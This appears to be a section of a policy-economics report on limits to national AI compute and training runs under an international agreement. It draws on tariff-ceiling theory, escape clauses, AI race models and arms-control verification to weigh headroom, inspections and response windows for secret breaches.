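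China's share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It separately estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all Chinese compute, and including it would raise China's share to between 7% and 8%. In an earlier count of known AI clusters, from May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the compute and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in that kind of data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

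A few companies also own most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. All Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

These figures do not show who trains frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI also finds that leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share could grow substantially within a few years. A country at its ceiling for total compute could therefore expand frontier training by moving chips from other work.

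### The rule applied to compute

The best ceiling in the compute model was a + s − 2e, where a is the party's own average use, s is the most its needs vary either way, and e is the harm per unit. Suppose that a is 100, s is 20, and e is 20 times the party's share of world compute. The best ceiling is then 120 minus 40 times the share.

| Share of world compute | Harm per unit (e) | Best ceiling (own average use = 100) | How often it binds |
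|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 118 | 5% |
| 10% | 2 | 116 | 10% |
| 15% | 3 | 114 | 15% |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 72% | 14.4 | 91 | 72% |
| 75% | 15 | 90 | 75% |

Headroom falls to zero when a party has 50% of the world's compute, and a party with more than that must accept a ceiling below its average use. A party with 75% gets a ceiling of 90, and one with 15% gets 114. The larger party can still use less than its ceiling when its needs are unusually low.

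Uncertainty about China's share hardly affects this result. Whether China has 5% or 15% of compute, its ceiling is between 114% and 118% of its average use. Uncertainty about that average use matters much more, because a threefold error in estimating it becomes almost a threefold error in the permitted number of chips.

By an argument similar to Ludema and Mayda's, if the United States and China negotiated alone, they would have little reason to count the risk their compute imposes on everyone else. If half the harm fell on countries outside the talks, the negotiators would use half of e. The 75% holder's ceiling would then rise from 90 to 105 and the 15% holder's from 114 to 117, so leaving other countries out would mainly benefit the leader.

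All of this assumes that e rises with share. One unit in the model is 1% of a party's own use, so it represents five times as many chips for a 75% holder as for a 15% holder. If every chip did the same harm, the larger holder's unit would do five times as much harm, but it would probably also be worth about five times as much to its owner. The two effects would then cancel, and both parties should get the same percentage of headroom. The leader should get less only if each of its extra chips does more harm, relative to its value, than one of the follower's.

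In trade, market power is a reason to give large importers less headroom than small ones, whose tariffs barely affect foreign prices. For compute, the most plausible substitute for market power is a party's lead. The leader's next model is the most likely to reach an unknown danger level first, and extra compute may help the leader towards a decisive military or economic advantage. The first risk depends on the size of the largest training run, which a limit on national totals controls only indirectly.

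### Catastrophe does not scale with share

Extra compute can harm others by raising the risk of a catastrophe that everyone suffers, or by making it more likely that one party wins and the rest lose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this distinction in a model of companies, dividing the obstacle to slowing down into impatience, the hazard to others and the contest to be first. A party's share of compute matters a good deal in the contest but may hardly matter for the shared hazard.

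If a run above the danger level produces a model that nobody can control, the damage is the same whether the developer's country holds 75% of the world's chips or 5%. If anything, a small country that considers only its own losses ignores more of the harm. Measured in lives, about 83% of the loss from a worldwide catastrophe would fall outside China, about 96% outside the United States, and almost all outside Singapore.

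A country can't be relied on to hold back, even if a catastrophe would hurt it too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the harm from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. A bigger catastrophe does not slow that race, because a player that waits could still be harmed by its rival's actions.

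A ceiling on single training runs should therefore be the same for every party. A higher limit for the follower would make sense only if its algorithms were worse, so that it needed more compute to train an equally dangerous model. That reason would disappear as soon as the follower copied the leader's methods.

An equal limit per run would still affect the parties differently. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States. Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days, but Horinger would need roughly nine months, which is about the longest run worth paying for. A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore rule out runs that the United States could easily carry out, but almost none that would be practical at Horinger.

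### Why the leader might refuse

The compute model gives the ceilings with the largest combined gain, but it does not ensure that each party gains. Suppose the 75% and 15% holders are the only parties and each bears all the harm from the other's compute. The leader then loses badly. The table compares the ceilings of 90 and 114 with having no agreement.

| Party | Cost of its own ceiling | Gain from the other's ceiling | Net result |
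|---|---|---|---|
| 75% holder | 112.5 | 1.4 | −111.2 |
| 15% holder | 0.9 | 168.8 | +167.9 |

The follower gains more than the leader loses, so it could in principle compensate the leader. Such a payment is unlikely, and without it the leader would refuse. The best pair of ceilings that leaves the leader no worse off is about 108 for the leader and 105 for the follower. This gives the higher ceiling to the leader instead of the follower and reduces the combined gain from about 57 to 16.

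Trade negotiators can avoid this problem more easily because countries trade many products. The United States may have market power in one product and another country may have it in a second, so each can offer tariff cuts the other wants. With compute, the leader has most of what the agreement restricts. A follower would have to offer something else, such as more intrusive inspections or concessions in another dispute. The leader might also value the follower's restraint more than the model assumes, especially if it expected to be overtaken.

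A second difficulty is that headroom for the follower shrinks the leader's lead. With shares of 72% and 10%, the United States has 7.2 times China's compute. The model's ceilings are about 91% of present use for the United States and 116% for China, so the ratio would fall to about 5.7 if both used all they were allowed. That is a modest change in hardware, but a government that regards its lead as its main protection may not accept any planned reduction. It would also need to consider how soon the follower could catch up after a breach.

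RAND models the choice between racing and restraint by weighing the perceived advantage of moving first against risks such as loss of control, and finds that incentives will probably continue to favour acceleration. President Trump's refusal to slow down is consistent with this finding. A proposal that requires the largest cut from the leading party and gives it little in return seems unlikely to succeed, however much it would benefit the parties combined.

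### Equal, proportional and converging ceilings

Negotiators could use a simpler rule to divide a limit on total compute. The table shows the results of several such rules for the present American and Chinese shares, with world compute at signing set to 100.

| Rule | US ceiling | China's ceiling | US headroom | China's headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 10% above present use | 79 | 11 | +10% | +10% |
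| Ceilings from the compute model | 66 | 12 | −9% | +16% |
| Equal, at present US use | 72 | 72 | 0 | +620% |
| Equal, at half the combined total | 41 | 41 | −43% | +310% |
| Converging, with the US held at present use and China's ceiling rising 50% a year | 72 | 10 at signing, 34 after three years, 72 after about five | 0 | 0 at signing |

Proportional ceilings are the easiest for the leader to accept because they preserve its advantage, but the follower may tolerate a permanent inequality only for a while. Japan, which had accepted a smaller battleship fleet in 1922, demanded a common upper limit in the mid-1930s and walked out of the London naval conference when Britain and the United States refused. A proportional rule also gives almost nothing to a country that has hardly begun to build, so the agreement would need a minimum allowance for newcomers.

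A proportional rule also rewards parties that overstate their use, so negotiators would need a trusted count of existing chips before calculating anyone's ceiling. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a system for monitoring compute that includes an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. The registry could supply that count. Enforcing an equal ceiling requires the same information, but the ceiling's level would not depend on what each party had declared.

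Equal ceilings are easy to defend in public. After SALT I gave the Soviet Union higher launcher limits, Congress asked that future treaties not leave American forces with lower limits. At Vladivostok in 1974, the two governments agreed in principle on 2,400 missiles and bombers each. The equal limit was practical because their forces were already similar in size. With a sevenfold difference in compute, an equal ceiling would either force a very large American cut or give China more room than it could use for years.

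The unused room would not be dangerous immediately. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and export controls restrict China's access to foreign chips. But the ceiling would not restrain China if those controls ended or Chinese production improved faster than expected. The United States would probably keep the export controls to protect its lead, and China would then have good reason to call the equality meaningless.

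A converging rule starts near present use and moves the parties towards a more equal division on agreed dates. Climate negotiators have discussed a similar idea called contraction and convergence, under which national emission allowances would gradually become equal per person. For compute, it would give the follower a reason to stay in the agreement and the leader time to learn whether inspections work. But the leader might withdraw before its advantage disappears. The parties could reduce that risk by converging on a fixed ratio, perhaps two to one, or by making each step conditional on the previous years' compliance.

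Ceilings on total compute that start nearly proportional and converge slowly to a fixed ratio look more workable than the ceilings from the model. The combined gain in the example would be smaller, but both governments might sign. These ceilings would have to operate under an equal limit on single runs, because convergence in total compute would otherwise bring a second country closer to the danger level.

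### Concentration among companies

The share rule treats each country as a single decision-maker, but several companies in the United States compete to build the most capable model. Splitting the country's compute among more companies could make the race more dangerous even if the total stayed the same.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper, analyses this case. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

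When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they continue to race even though each expects that achieving AGI would do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

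How a compute cap affects safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With few firms, the extra resources can also make its arrival safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. A cap that reduces every firm's resources would therefore delay AGI in both cases, but might make it less safe if there are few firms.

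This result is theoretical, and it is hard to say which side of the critical number the industry is on. It also assumes that a limit reduces the resources available for both speed and safety. A ceiling on single training runs need not reduce the resources for safety, because a developer can use the remaining chips for safety work. A cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research would protect safety work more directly. The result is a stronger objection to a tight limit on total chips, unless that limit comes with a minimum share for safety.

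The model suggests that fewer firms can be safer, which is in tension with a share rule that sets the tightest limit for the largest holder. The two are compatible if the treaty limits each country's total compute and each government decides how many companies may share it. A government could limit the number of frontier developers or require them to work together. A few companies would then hold more power, a drawback that a model of accidents and speed does not capture. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can reduce risk in some circumstances, which might give a government a way to influence the race without handing it to one private company.

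Setting the ceiling for a country as a whole also reduces the headroom needed for ordinary shocks, because if companies' needs vary independently, one company's unexpected demand will often coincide with another's spare capacity. With four equally large companies, the typical percentage variation in their combined needs is half that of a single company. As a rough illustration, cutting s from 20 to 10 in the compute model lowers the best ceiling from 112 to 102 when e is 4. A large country with several developers may therefore need proportionally less headroom than a small country with one, even if their chips are equally harmful. This works only if companies can transfer chips or permits quickly, and it would not help if a wave of cyberattacks raised every company's needs at once.

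## How private information about needs and progress changes the ceiling

In the compute model, the only thing a party knows that the other side doesn't is the shock to its own need. The other side knows the party's average need, how widely its needs vary and how much harm its compute does to others. Real governments would have to guess at all of this, and each would know things about its own AI programme that its rival would very much want to know.

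### What a rival cannot see

A government may be unsure how much compute its rival needs, how capable the rival's models are, or how efficient the rival's algorithms are. These questions call for different evidence, and a rival has different reasons to mislead others about each one.

Chip records can show how much compute a party has, but not how much it would lose by having less. A party that wants a high ceiling will therefore overstate its need.

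Outsiders can test a model's capability once the developer releases it, but they can't test the models a company uses internally, which may be months ahead. A party might overstate or understate the progress of these internal models. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. South Africa instead built several nuclear weapons in secret, which helped it avoid a race and a stronger international response.

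Efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each FLOP, is probably the hardest quantity to observe. It comes from ideas and code, so a data centre looks the same from outside after its engineers find a better training method. If a party's ceiling fell as its algorithms improved, the party would have a strong incentive to understate its efficiency.

### Why a ceiling can't follow reported need

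The simplest way to deal with uncertainty about need is to ask each party to report its need and then allow it the amount that is best for both sides. In the compute model, with an average need of 100, shocks of up to 20 in either direction and a harm of 15 per unit, a party that reports a shock of r would receive an allowance of 85 + r.

A party with no shock wants 100, so it reports a shock of 15. Any party whose true shock is 5 or more reports the maximum of 20 and receives 105. The reports then contain almost no information, and the rule works exactly like a plain ceiling of 105, 15 higher than the best ceiling. The average loss is 84.4, compared with 56.3 under the best ceiling and 112.5 with no agreement.

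Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, give the general condition that such a rule has to meet. If x(r) is the amount granted to a party that reports r, and v is the party's own payoff, then

v(x(θ), θ) ≥ v(x(r), θ) for every true need θ and every report r.

The condition is that no party can do better by reporting a need other than its own. A plain ceiling meets it, but the first phase of the EU's carbon market, which relied heavily on companies' own estimates, did not.

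### Equal FLOP, unequal effect

Suppose the United States and China both accept a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run, but one has algorithms three times as efficient as the other's. Its largest legal run is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the other's methods. If a model becomes dangerous at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the less efficient methods, the less efficient party can reach only half the danger level, while the more efficient party can exceed it by 50% and still comply.

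If negotiators know only that the rival's efficiency is between a third and three times their own, the rival's largest legal run could be equivalent to anything from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A common ceiling has to be safe even when the more efficient party trains up to it, which in this example means less than 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the danger level for the less efficient party. Uncertainty about efficiency is therefore a reason to reduce headroom, unlike uncertainty about need, which is a reason to increase it.

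Negotiators could try to correct for the difference by giving the more efficient party a lower ceiling. An inspector could ask each side to train a small model under observation and measure how well it performs for its compute. But this test can only show that a party's algorithms are at least as good as the ones it chose to use, and each party would want to hide its better algorithms to get a higher ceiling. Fuller evidence would require access to the training code, which a rival could copy.

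Sharing algorithms would reduce the problem. Plan A would have companies publish their research, which would tend to equalise efficiency. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) examines a narrower bargain, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The laggard can still resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. It can work even with imperfect monitoring, but a leader that sees its algorithms as its main advantage may still refuse.

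### How knowledge of a rival affects risk

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that whether more openness about capability makes a race safer depends on how decisive a small lead is.

In their model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each has a capability drawn at random from the same range and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance k is its capability minus its safety. State i beats state j with probability

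1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and more than 99% if m is 50. The winner then deploys the technology, and its safety level is the chance that this goes well. A disaster is worth 0 to both states and a safe win is worth 1. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them.

The paper compares three conditions: states know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own (private knowledge), or know everyone's (public knowledge). Having no knowledge is always at least as safe as having private knowledge, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. But real states know something about their own programmes, so the choice in practice is between private and public knowledge.

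Public knowledge makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has room to be careful, but it makes them cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. In the limiting case of a perfectly decisive race with public knowledge, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is two-thirds with a lead of 0.3 and zero with a lead of 0.9. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer when m is higher.

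Historical cases illustrate the results. The US Air Force believed Khrushchev's claims and expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of this buildup. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik revealed a close contest and made the United States hurry. These cases show how the mechanism could work but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit.

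There is also evidence against the claim that laggards give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely. The experiment used a repeated game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how long they had to catch up. A state that has time to recover may respond to learning that it is behind by taking more risks.

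The model contains no ceiling, so its implications for headroom have to be inferred. If a race is decisive and the parties are close, each will probably use any headroom it has and also cut safety, so publishing capabilities would make generous headroom more dangerous. Publishing them makes headroom safer when a race is less decisive. Estimates of the American lead over China run from four months to more than a year, and it is unclear whether that counts as close. How decisive a race is can also change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942, American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and they spent far more to speed it up. If AI follows the same pattern, headroom that is tolerable early in an agreement may not be tolerable later.

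The model also leaves out agreements, voluntary disclosure and spying, and each state chooses only once. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that when states can make agreements, information can also help them base their behaviour on what other states do.

### Hidden progress in a repeated race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously choose how fast to improve their capabilities while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm that keeps to the pace of safety ("pacing") does so because it expects that speeding up would lead its rival to race.

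The firms can then hide their progress for a fixed period, until they deploy a new AI model. A firm that secretly races during this lag builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival responds. Pacing fails at any lag when the risk of disaster is low and holds at any lag when the risk is high. In between, it holds only up to a maximum lag. With the profit and discount values from one of the paper's examples and a constant disaster risk above the safety line, that maximum is zero at a risk of 0.5, about 0.2 at 0.7 and about 0.6 at 0.9. These lags are in the theoretical model's own units and can't be converted into months.

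Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Amodei proposed such evaluators as the first step towards pacing. This is a reason for a treaty to pair a tight ceiling with reports on internal models. This reasoning partly conflicts with the finding that openness is dangerous in a close and decisive race, but that finding assumes no agreement exists, and openness is safer when the parties can use it to enforce a limit.

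A party that can't tell whether its rival has stopped may also wait for the rival to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, high disaster risk and imperfect monitoring together produce a war of attrition, in which each firm would stop if the other did.

### When a moratorium is stable

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control does harm C to both states, and C can exceed 1.

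The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability, Δ, and on a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. The formula is the one that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with σ equal to 1/m, so greater uncertainty here means a less decisive race. A mutual pause is stable if neither state would gain by racing alone. For the laggard, which is harder to satisfy, this requires

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1,

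where P is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The table applies this condition, and the corresponding one for a mutual race, to four cases.

| Case | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Mutual race is also stable if C is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capabilities, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same with σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal capabilities, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
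| Leader ahead by 0.3, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 3.9 | Never |

In the first case, the states would keep to a pause if losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual race is also stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Doubling σ lowers both thresholds, because a state that races is less sure of winning. In the last case, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing for some range of C, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

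This gives some support to a ceiling with no headroom. If both governments think the loss of control would be much worse than losing the race, they can accept a complete halt without waiting to understand the technology better. But the model doesn't include a ceiling between a pause and a race, so it can't show whether a modest amount of headroom would keep the laggard in the agreement.

The "pause" is also more attractive than a real halt, because in the formulas one of the states still wins when both pause. A pause therefore means developing superintelligence slowly and safely. Neither state would win under a moratorium that lasted for decades.

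Both states in the model also know the gap exactly, so the model's uncertainty is not about the rival. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases, but they do not model it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, since private knowledge increased risk in their less decisive races. The case with σ at 0.2 corresponds to an m of 5, just on the less decisive side of the crossover, although the two models define the choices and the cost of disaster differently. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers, the philosophers also concede that problems of trust and verification could prevent a moratorium even if both states wanted one.

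### A low ceiling with an escape clause

Headroom under the ceiling lets a party respond to a shock without proving anything. The alternative is a low ceiling with an escape clause, which lets a party exceed the limit after showing, under inspection, that a stated condition holds. Trade agreements have long included such clauses. The United States put one in its 1942 agreement with Mexico, and in 1945 Congress pressed President Truman to include one in every future trade agreement.

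Beshkar and Bond add an escape clause to the theory of tariff ceilings. A government can pay for an inspection that reveals its true need, after which it may charge the tariff that is best for the two countries jointly. Inspection is worthwhile only when the joint gain from moving to that tariff exceeds the cost. They show that much of the analysis doesn't depend on trade. It requires that a party with greater need wants more, that its extra use harms others, and that each level of need has a single best joint choice, which rises with need. The compute model meets these conditions.

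With a harm of 15 per unit, the best plain ceiling is 90. At the largest shock the joint optimum is 105, so the ceiling is 15 too low and the loss is 15²/2, or 112.5. An inspection is worth having if it costs less than this, which is a little over 2% of the roughly 5,000 the party gains on average from its compute.

Once such an inspection is available, the whole ceiling should change. Let k be the cost of an inspection. If k is below e²/2 and e is no greater than s, the best ceiling is

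a − s − e + √(2k),

and the party escapes in a fraction 1 − √(2k)/s of cases.

| Cost of an inspection | Best ceiling | How often the party escapes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 112.5 | 90 | Never | 56.3 |
| 72 | 77 | 40% | 43.2 |
| 50 | 75 | 50% | 33.3 |
| 18 | 71 | 70% | 14.4 |
| 2 | 67 | 90% | 1.9 |

The ceiling drops from 90 to 80 as soon as inspection becomes worthwhile, and at 80 or below the party never has headroom. So the best agreement uses either headroom or an escape clause, but not both. Beshkar and Bond find the same for tariffs when every level of need is equally likely and the importer's and the world's preferences move closer together as need rises. Under other assumptions, the best agreement can use both.

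Cheaper inspection lowers the ceiling in the table, consistent with the paper's general result. Greater harm to others also favours an escape clause. The break-even cost rises from 8 when e is 4 to 50 when e is 10 and 112.5 when e is 15. It stops rising at 200 once e reaches 20, because from then on the best plain ceiling binds in every case.

For frontier AI, unconditional headroom under the cap may do a lot of harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an illustrative calibration in which three competing companies pass through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule would stretch it to 69. The gap between private and joint choices is wide enough to suggest such harm, although the calibration covers the speed of companies rather than the compute of states.

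The table also shows that when inspection is cheap, the party exceeds the ceiling most of the time, so the "escape" becomes a licence it needs for ordinary work. This weakness may be acceptable for a few very large training runs a year, but not for every decision to install chips.

### Safeguards in the WTO

WTO members can exceed a tariff ceiling through temporary measures such as safeguards, which protect an industry that imports have seriously injured. The government must first investigate and show the injury, which is slow and expensive. Governments have used this route much less than headroom. In Beshkar and Bond's comparison of 106 members, more than half of products had headroom in 2007, but between 1995 and 2010 governments opened safeguard cases on only 0.4% of products and adopted measures on fewer than half of those.

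The pattern across products fits the theory. The table compares products at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the importer's market power, which determines how much a tariff harms foreign producers.

| Measure of market power | Chance of headroom: low power | Chance of headroom: high power | Chance of a safeguard: low power | Chance of a safeguard: high power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on foreign prices | 81% | 67% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
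| Share of world imports | 89% | 59% | 0.05% | 1% |

Governments used safeguards more often where their tariffs did more harm, though still very rarely. The reason is harder to establish, because a low ceiling could itself raise imports, and therefore the measure of market power. When studying the level of the ceiling, the economists address this problem by using conditions in other countries as a stand-in for market power, but they report no such test for safeguards.

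Kuenzel's *WTO Tariff Commitments and Temporary Protection* tests whether governments substitute one form of flexibility for the other. In 30 countries from 1996 to 2014, products with no headroom were nearly five times as likely to face an investigation the following year as products with more than 40 percentage points of headroom. The relationship remained after allowing for business cycles, import competition and retaliation. These investigations include anti-dumping cases, which are more common than safeguards partly because they require less proof. Parties to a compute agreement with two escape routes would presumably also prefer the easier one.

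Studies that Kuenzel reviews found that governments often open anti-dumping cases to retaliate against cases brought by others. The world share of products under temporary protection rose from 0.5% in 1990 to 2.5% in 2015. A party can therefore come to use an escape clause routinely or to retaliate, unless someone else controls access to it.

### What a compute escape clause would need

The condition that triggers an escape from the cap should be specific and largely outside the party's control, such as a sustained wave of attacks on hospitals and power grids that existing models can't stop. A rival's progress should not count, because extra compute is most dangerous to others when the parties are racing. The threshold also has to be stricter than a party would choose for itself, since the party ignores the harm to others. In the example with an inspection cost of 50, a party would gain by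 applying in about two-thirds of cases, but escape is jointly worthwhile in only half. Trade law's requirement of "serious" injury similarly makes the threshold stricter.

A party requesting extra compute for an emergency would have to show that the emergency is real, that it can't meet the need with its existing models and permitted chips, and that the extra compute goes to the stated purpose. Inspectors could check the last point by comparing a declared training plan with the chips' records. A request should state a maximum number of FLOP, and no emergency, however serious, should justify a run above the danger level minus its safety margin.

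WTO members investigate and judge their own claims first, then defend them if another member complains. That order would not work for training runs, because the model would already exist by the time a complaint succeeded. The veto in MIRI's draft agreement would let the United States and China each block the other's requests for strategic reasons. A panel with a majority from other states and a fixed number of days to vote would be harder to block. To help a country under attack, it would also have to decide faster than trade investigators do.

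A time limit is harder to apply to a training run than to a tariff or extra chips, because the trained model still exists after the permission expires. The clause would therefore need to specify in advance where the weights are kept, who may run the model and for what, and whether the party must delete it afterwards. Inspectors can watch a deletion but can hardly prove that nobody made a copy. This is a strong reason to grant extra chips for running existing models before granting a larger training run.

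### The conflict between transparency and secrecy

An escape clause depends on inspection, which reveals more than whether a state is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons programme to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and for many weapons no arrangement meets both conditions.

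The test-ban talks of 1963 ran into this problem. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a comprehensive ban would have required on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

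An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks applies the argument to training compute. To check whether a run stayed below a threshold, an inspector may need to see chip inventories, network connections and the workload itself. A rival could use this information to learn how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its training. AI increases the risk because better analysis reveals more from the same records, including old ones that an inspector has stored.

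The evidence for an emergency can be just as sensitive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that estimating the danger AI-enabled cyberattacks pose to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A government that applied for extra compute to defend its power grid might have to show its main rival where the grid is weakest.

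In the compute model, lost secrets add to the cost of an inspection. If the inspection costs 50 and the exposure adds 70 of net damage, the total of 120 exceeds the break-even cost of 112.5, and headroom is better. A party may refuse to apply even when the rival gains as much from a secret as the party loses, which leaves the joint total unchanged. In the example, escape becomes jointly worthwhile when exceeding the ceiling is worth 200 to the party. At that point, after paying 50 for the inspection, the party would accept the loss of secrets worth up to 150.

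This difficulty is greatest for the leader because it has the most valuable secrets. But the leader's extra compute also probably does the most harm to others, which is a reason to give it an escape clause instead of headroom.

An escape inspection is voluntary, which partly addresses the risk of exposing sensitive information. The party chooses when to apply and can stay under the ceiling if an inspection would reveal too much. It could also do the extra training in a purpose-built facility, with no military or commercial work on the same chips. An article in War on the Rocks calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the party can separate the proof of compliance from everything else and check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Chips that use cryptography to certify how a party used them, without revealing the details, might help, but whether this would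 work against a determined state is still conjecture.

Neither solution makes the ordinary ceiling easier to verify. Both work better for a single training run than for a country's whole stock of chips, because a run has a start, a location and a declared size, so a party can isolate it, and the potential harm is large enough to justify an expensive inspection. A party that needs more chips to run existing models would have to justify work spread across many sites, and inspecting that work would prevent less harm. Limits on single runs should therefore have little or no headroom and a narrow escape clause, while limits on total chips should rely more on headroom.

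## Checking that a breach could be answered in time

A party that exceeds the ceiling without first asking to use the escape clause may already have the chips it needs, because a ceiling on single training runs lets it own far more than its largest legal run requires. The others then have to discover the forbidden run, agree on what it means and act before it produces a model that changes their position. The response window is the time they have to do this. If a cheater could finish the run before the others could respond, the ceiling fails, even if it is safely below the danger level.

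### How fast a follower could catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates the response window for a pause between a leading country and a follower. Neither may advance its AI capabilities for 36 months, but both continue safety research and keep installing chips. The follower starts six months behind and could secretly resume development while the leader remains paused.

The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds an amount a each month, and knowledge that spreads from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap. If the gap is G when the secret programme starts, the follower draws level after

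ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so the follower needs more than six months. In Gan's example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and catching up takes 12 months. Gan fitted the model to that figure, which comes from AI Futures Project's estimate for China, so the model isn't independent evidence for it.

The formula treats the follower's own research speed as constant, but in the full model it rises as the follower installs chips. Research speed grows with the square root of installed compute, which doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has the same gap to close but more chips. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months for a programme that starts after one year and 5.74 months for one that starts after two, even though both parties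 have complied until then and the visible gap hasn't changed.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. An inspection system that took ten months to uncover a breach would be fast enough at signing but too slow a year later.

### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. The answer depends on what each outcome is worth to them. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a further 4. The two countries split the value of control evenly if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

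| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances while the other waits | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of catching a secret programme within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the monitors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

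m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

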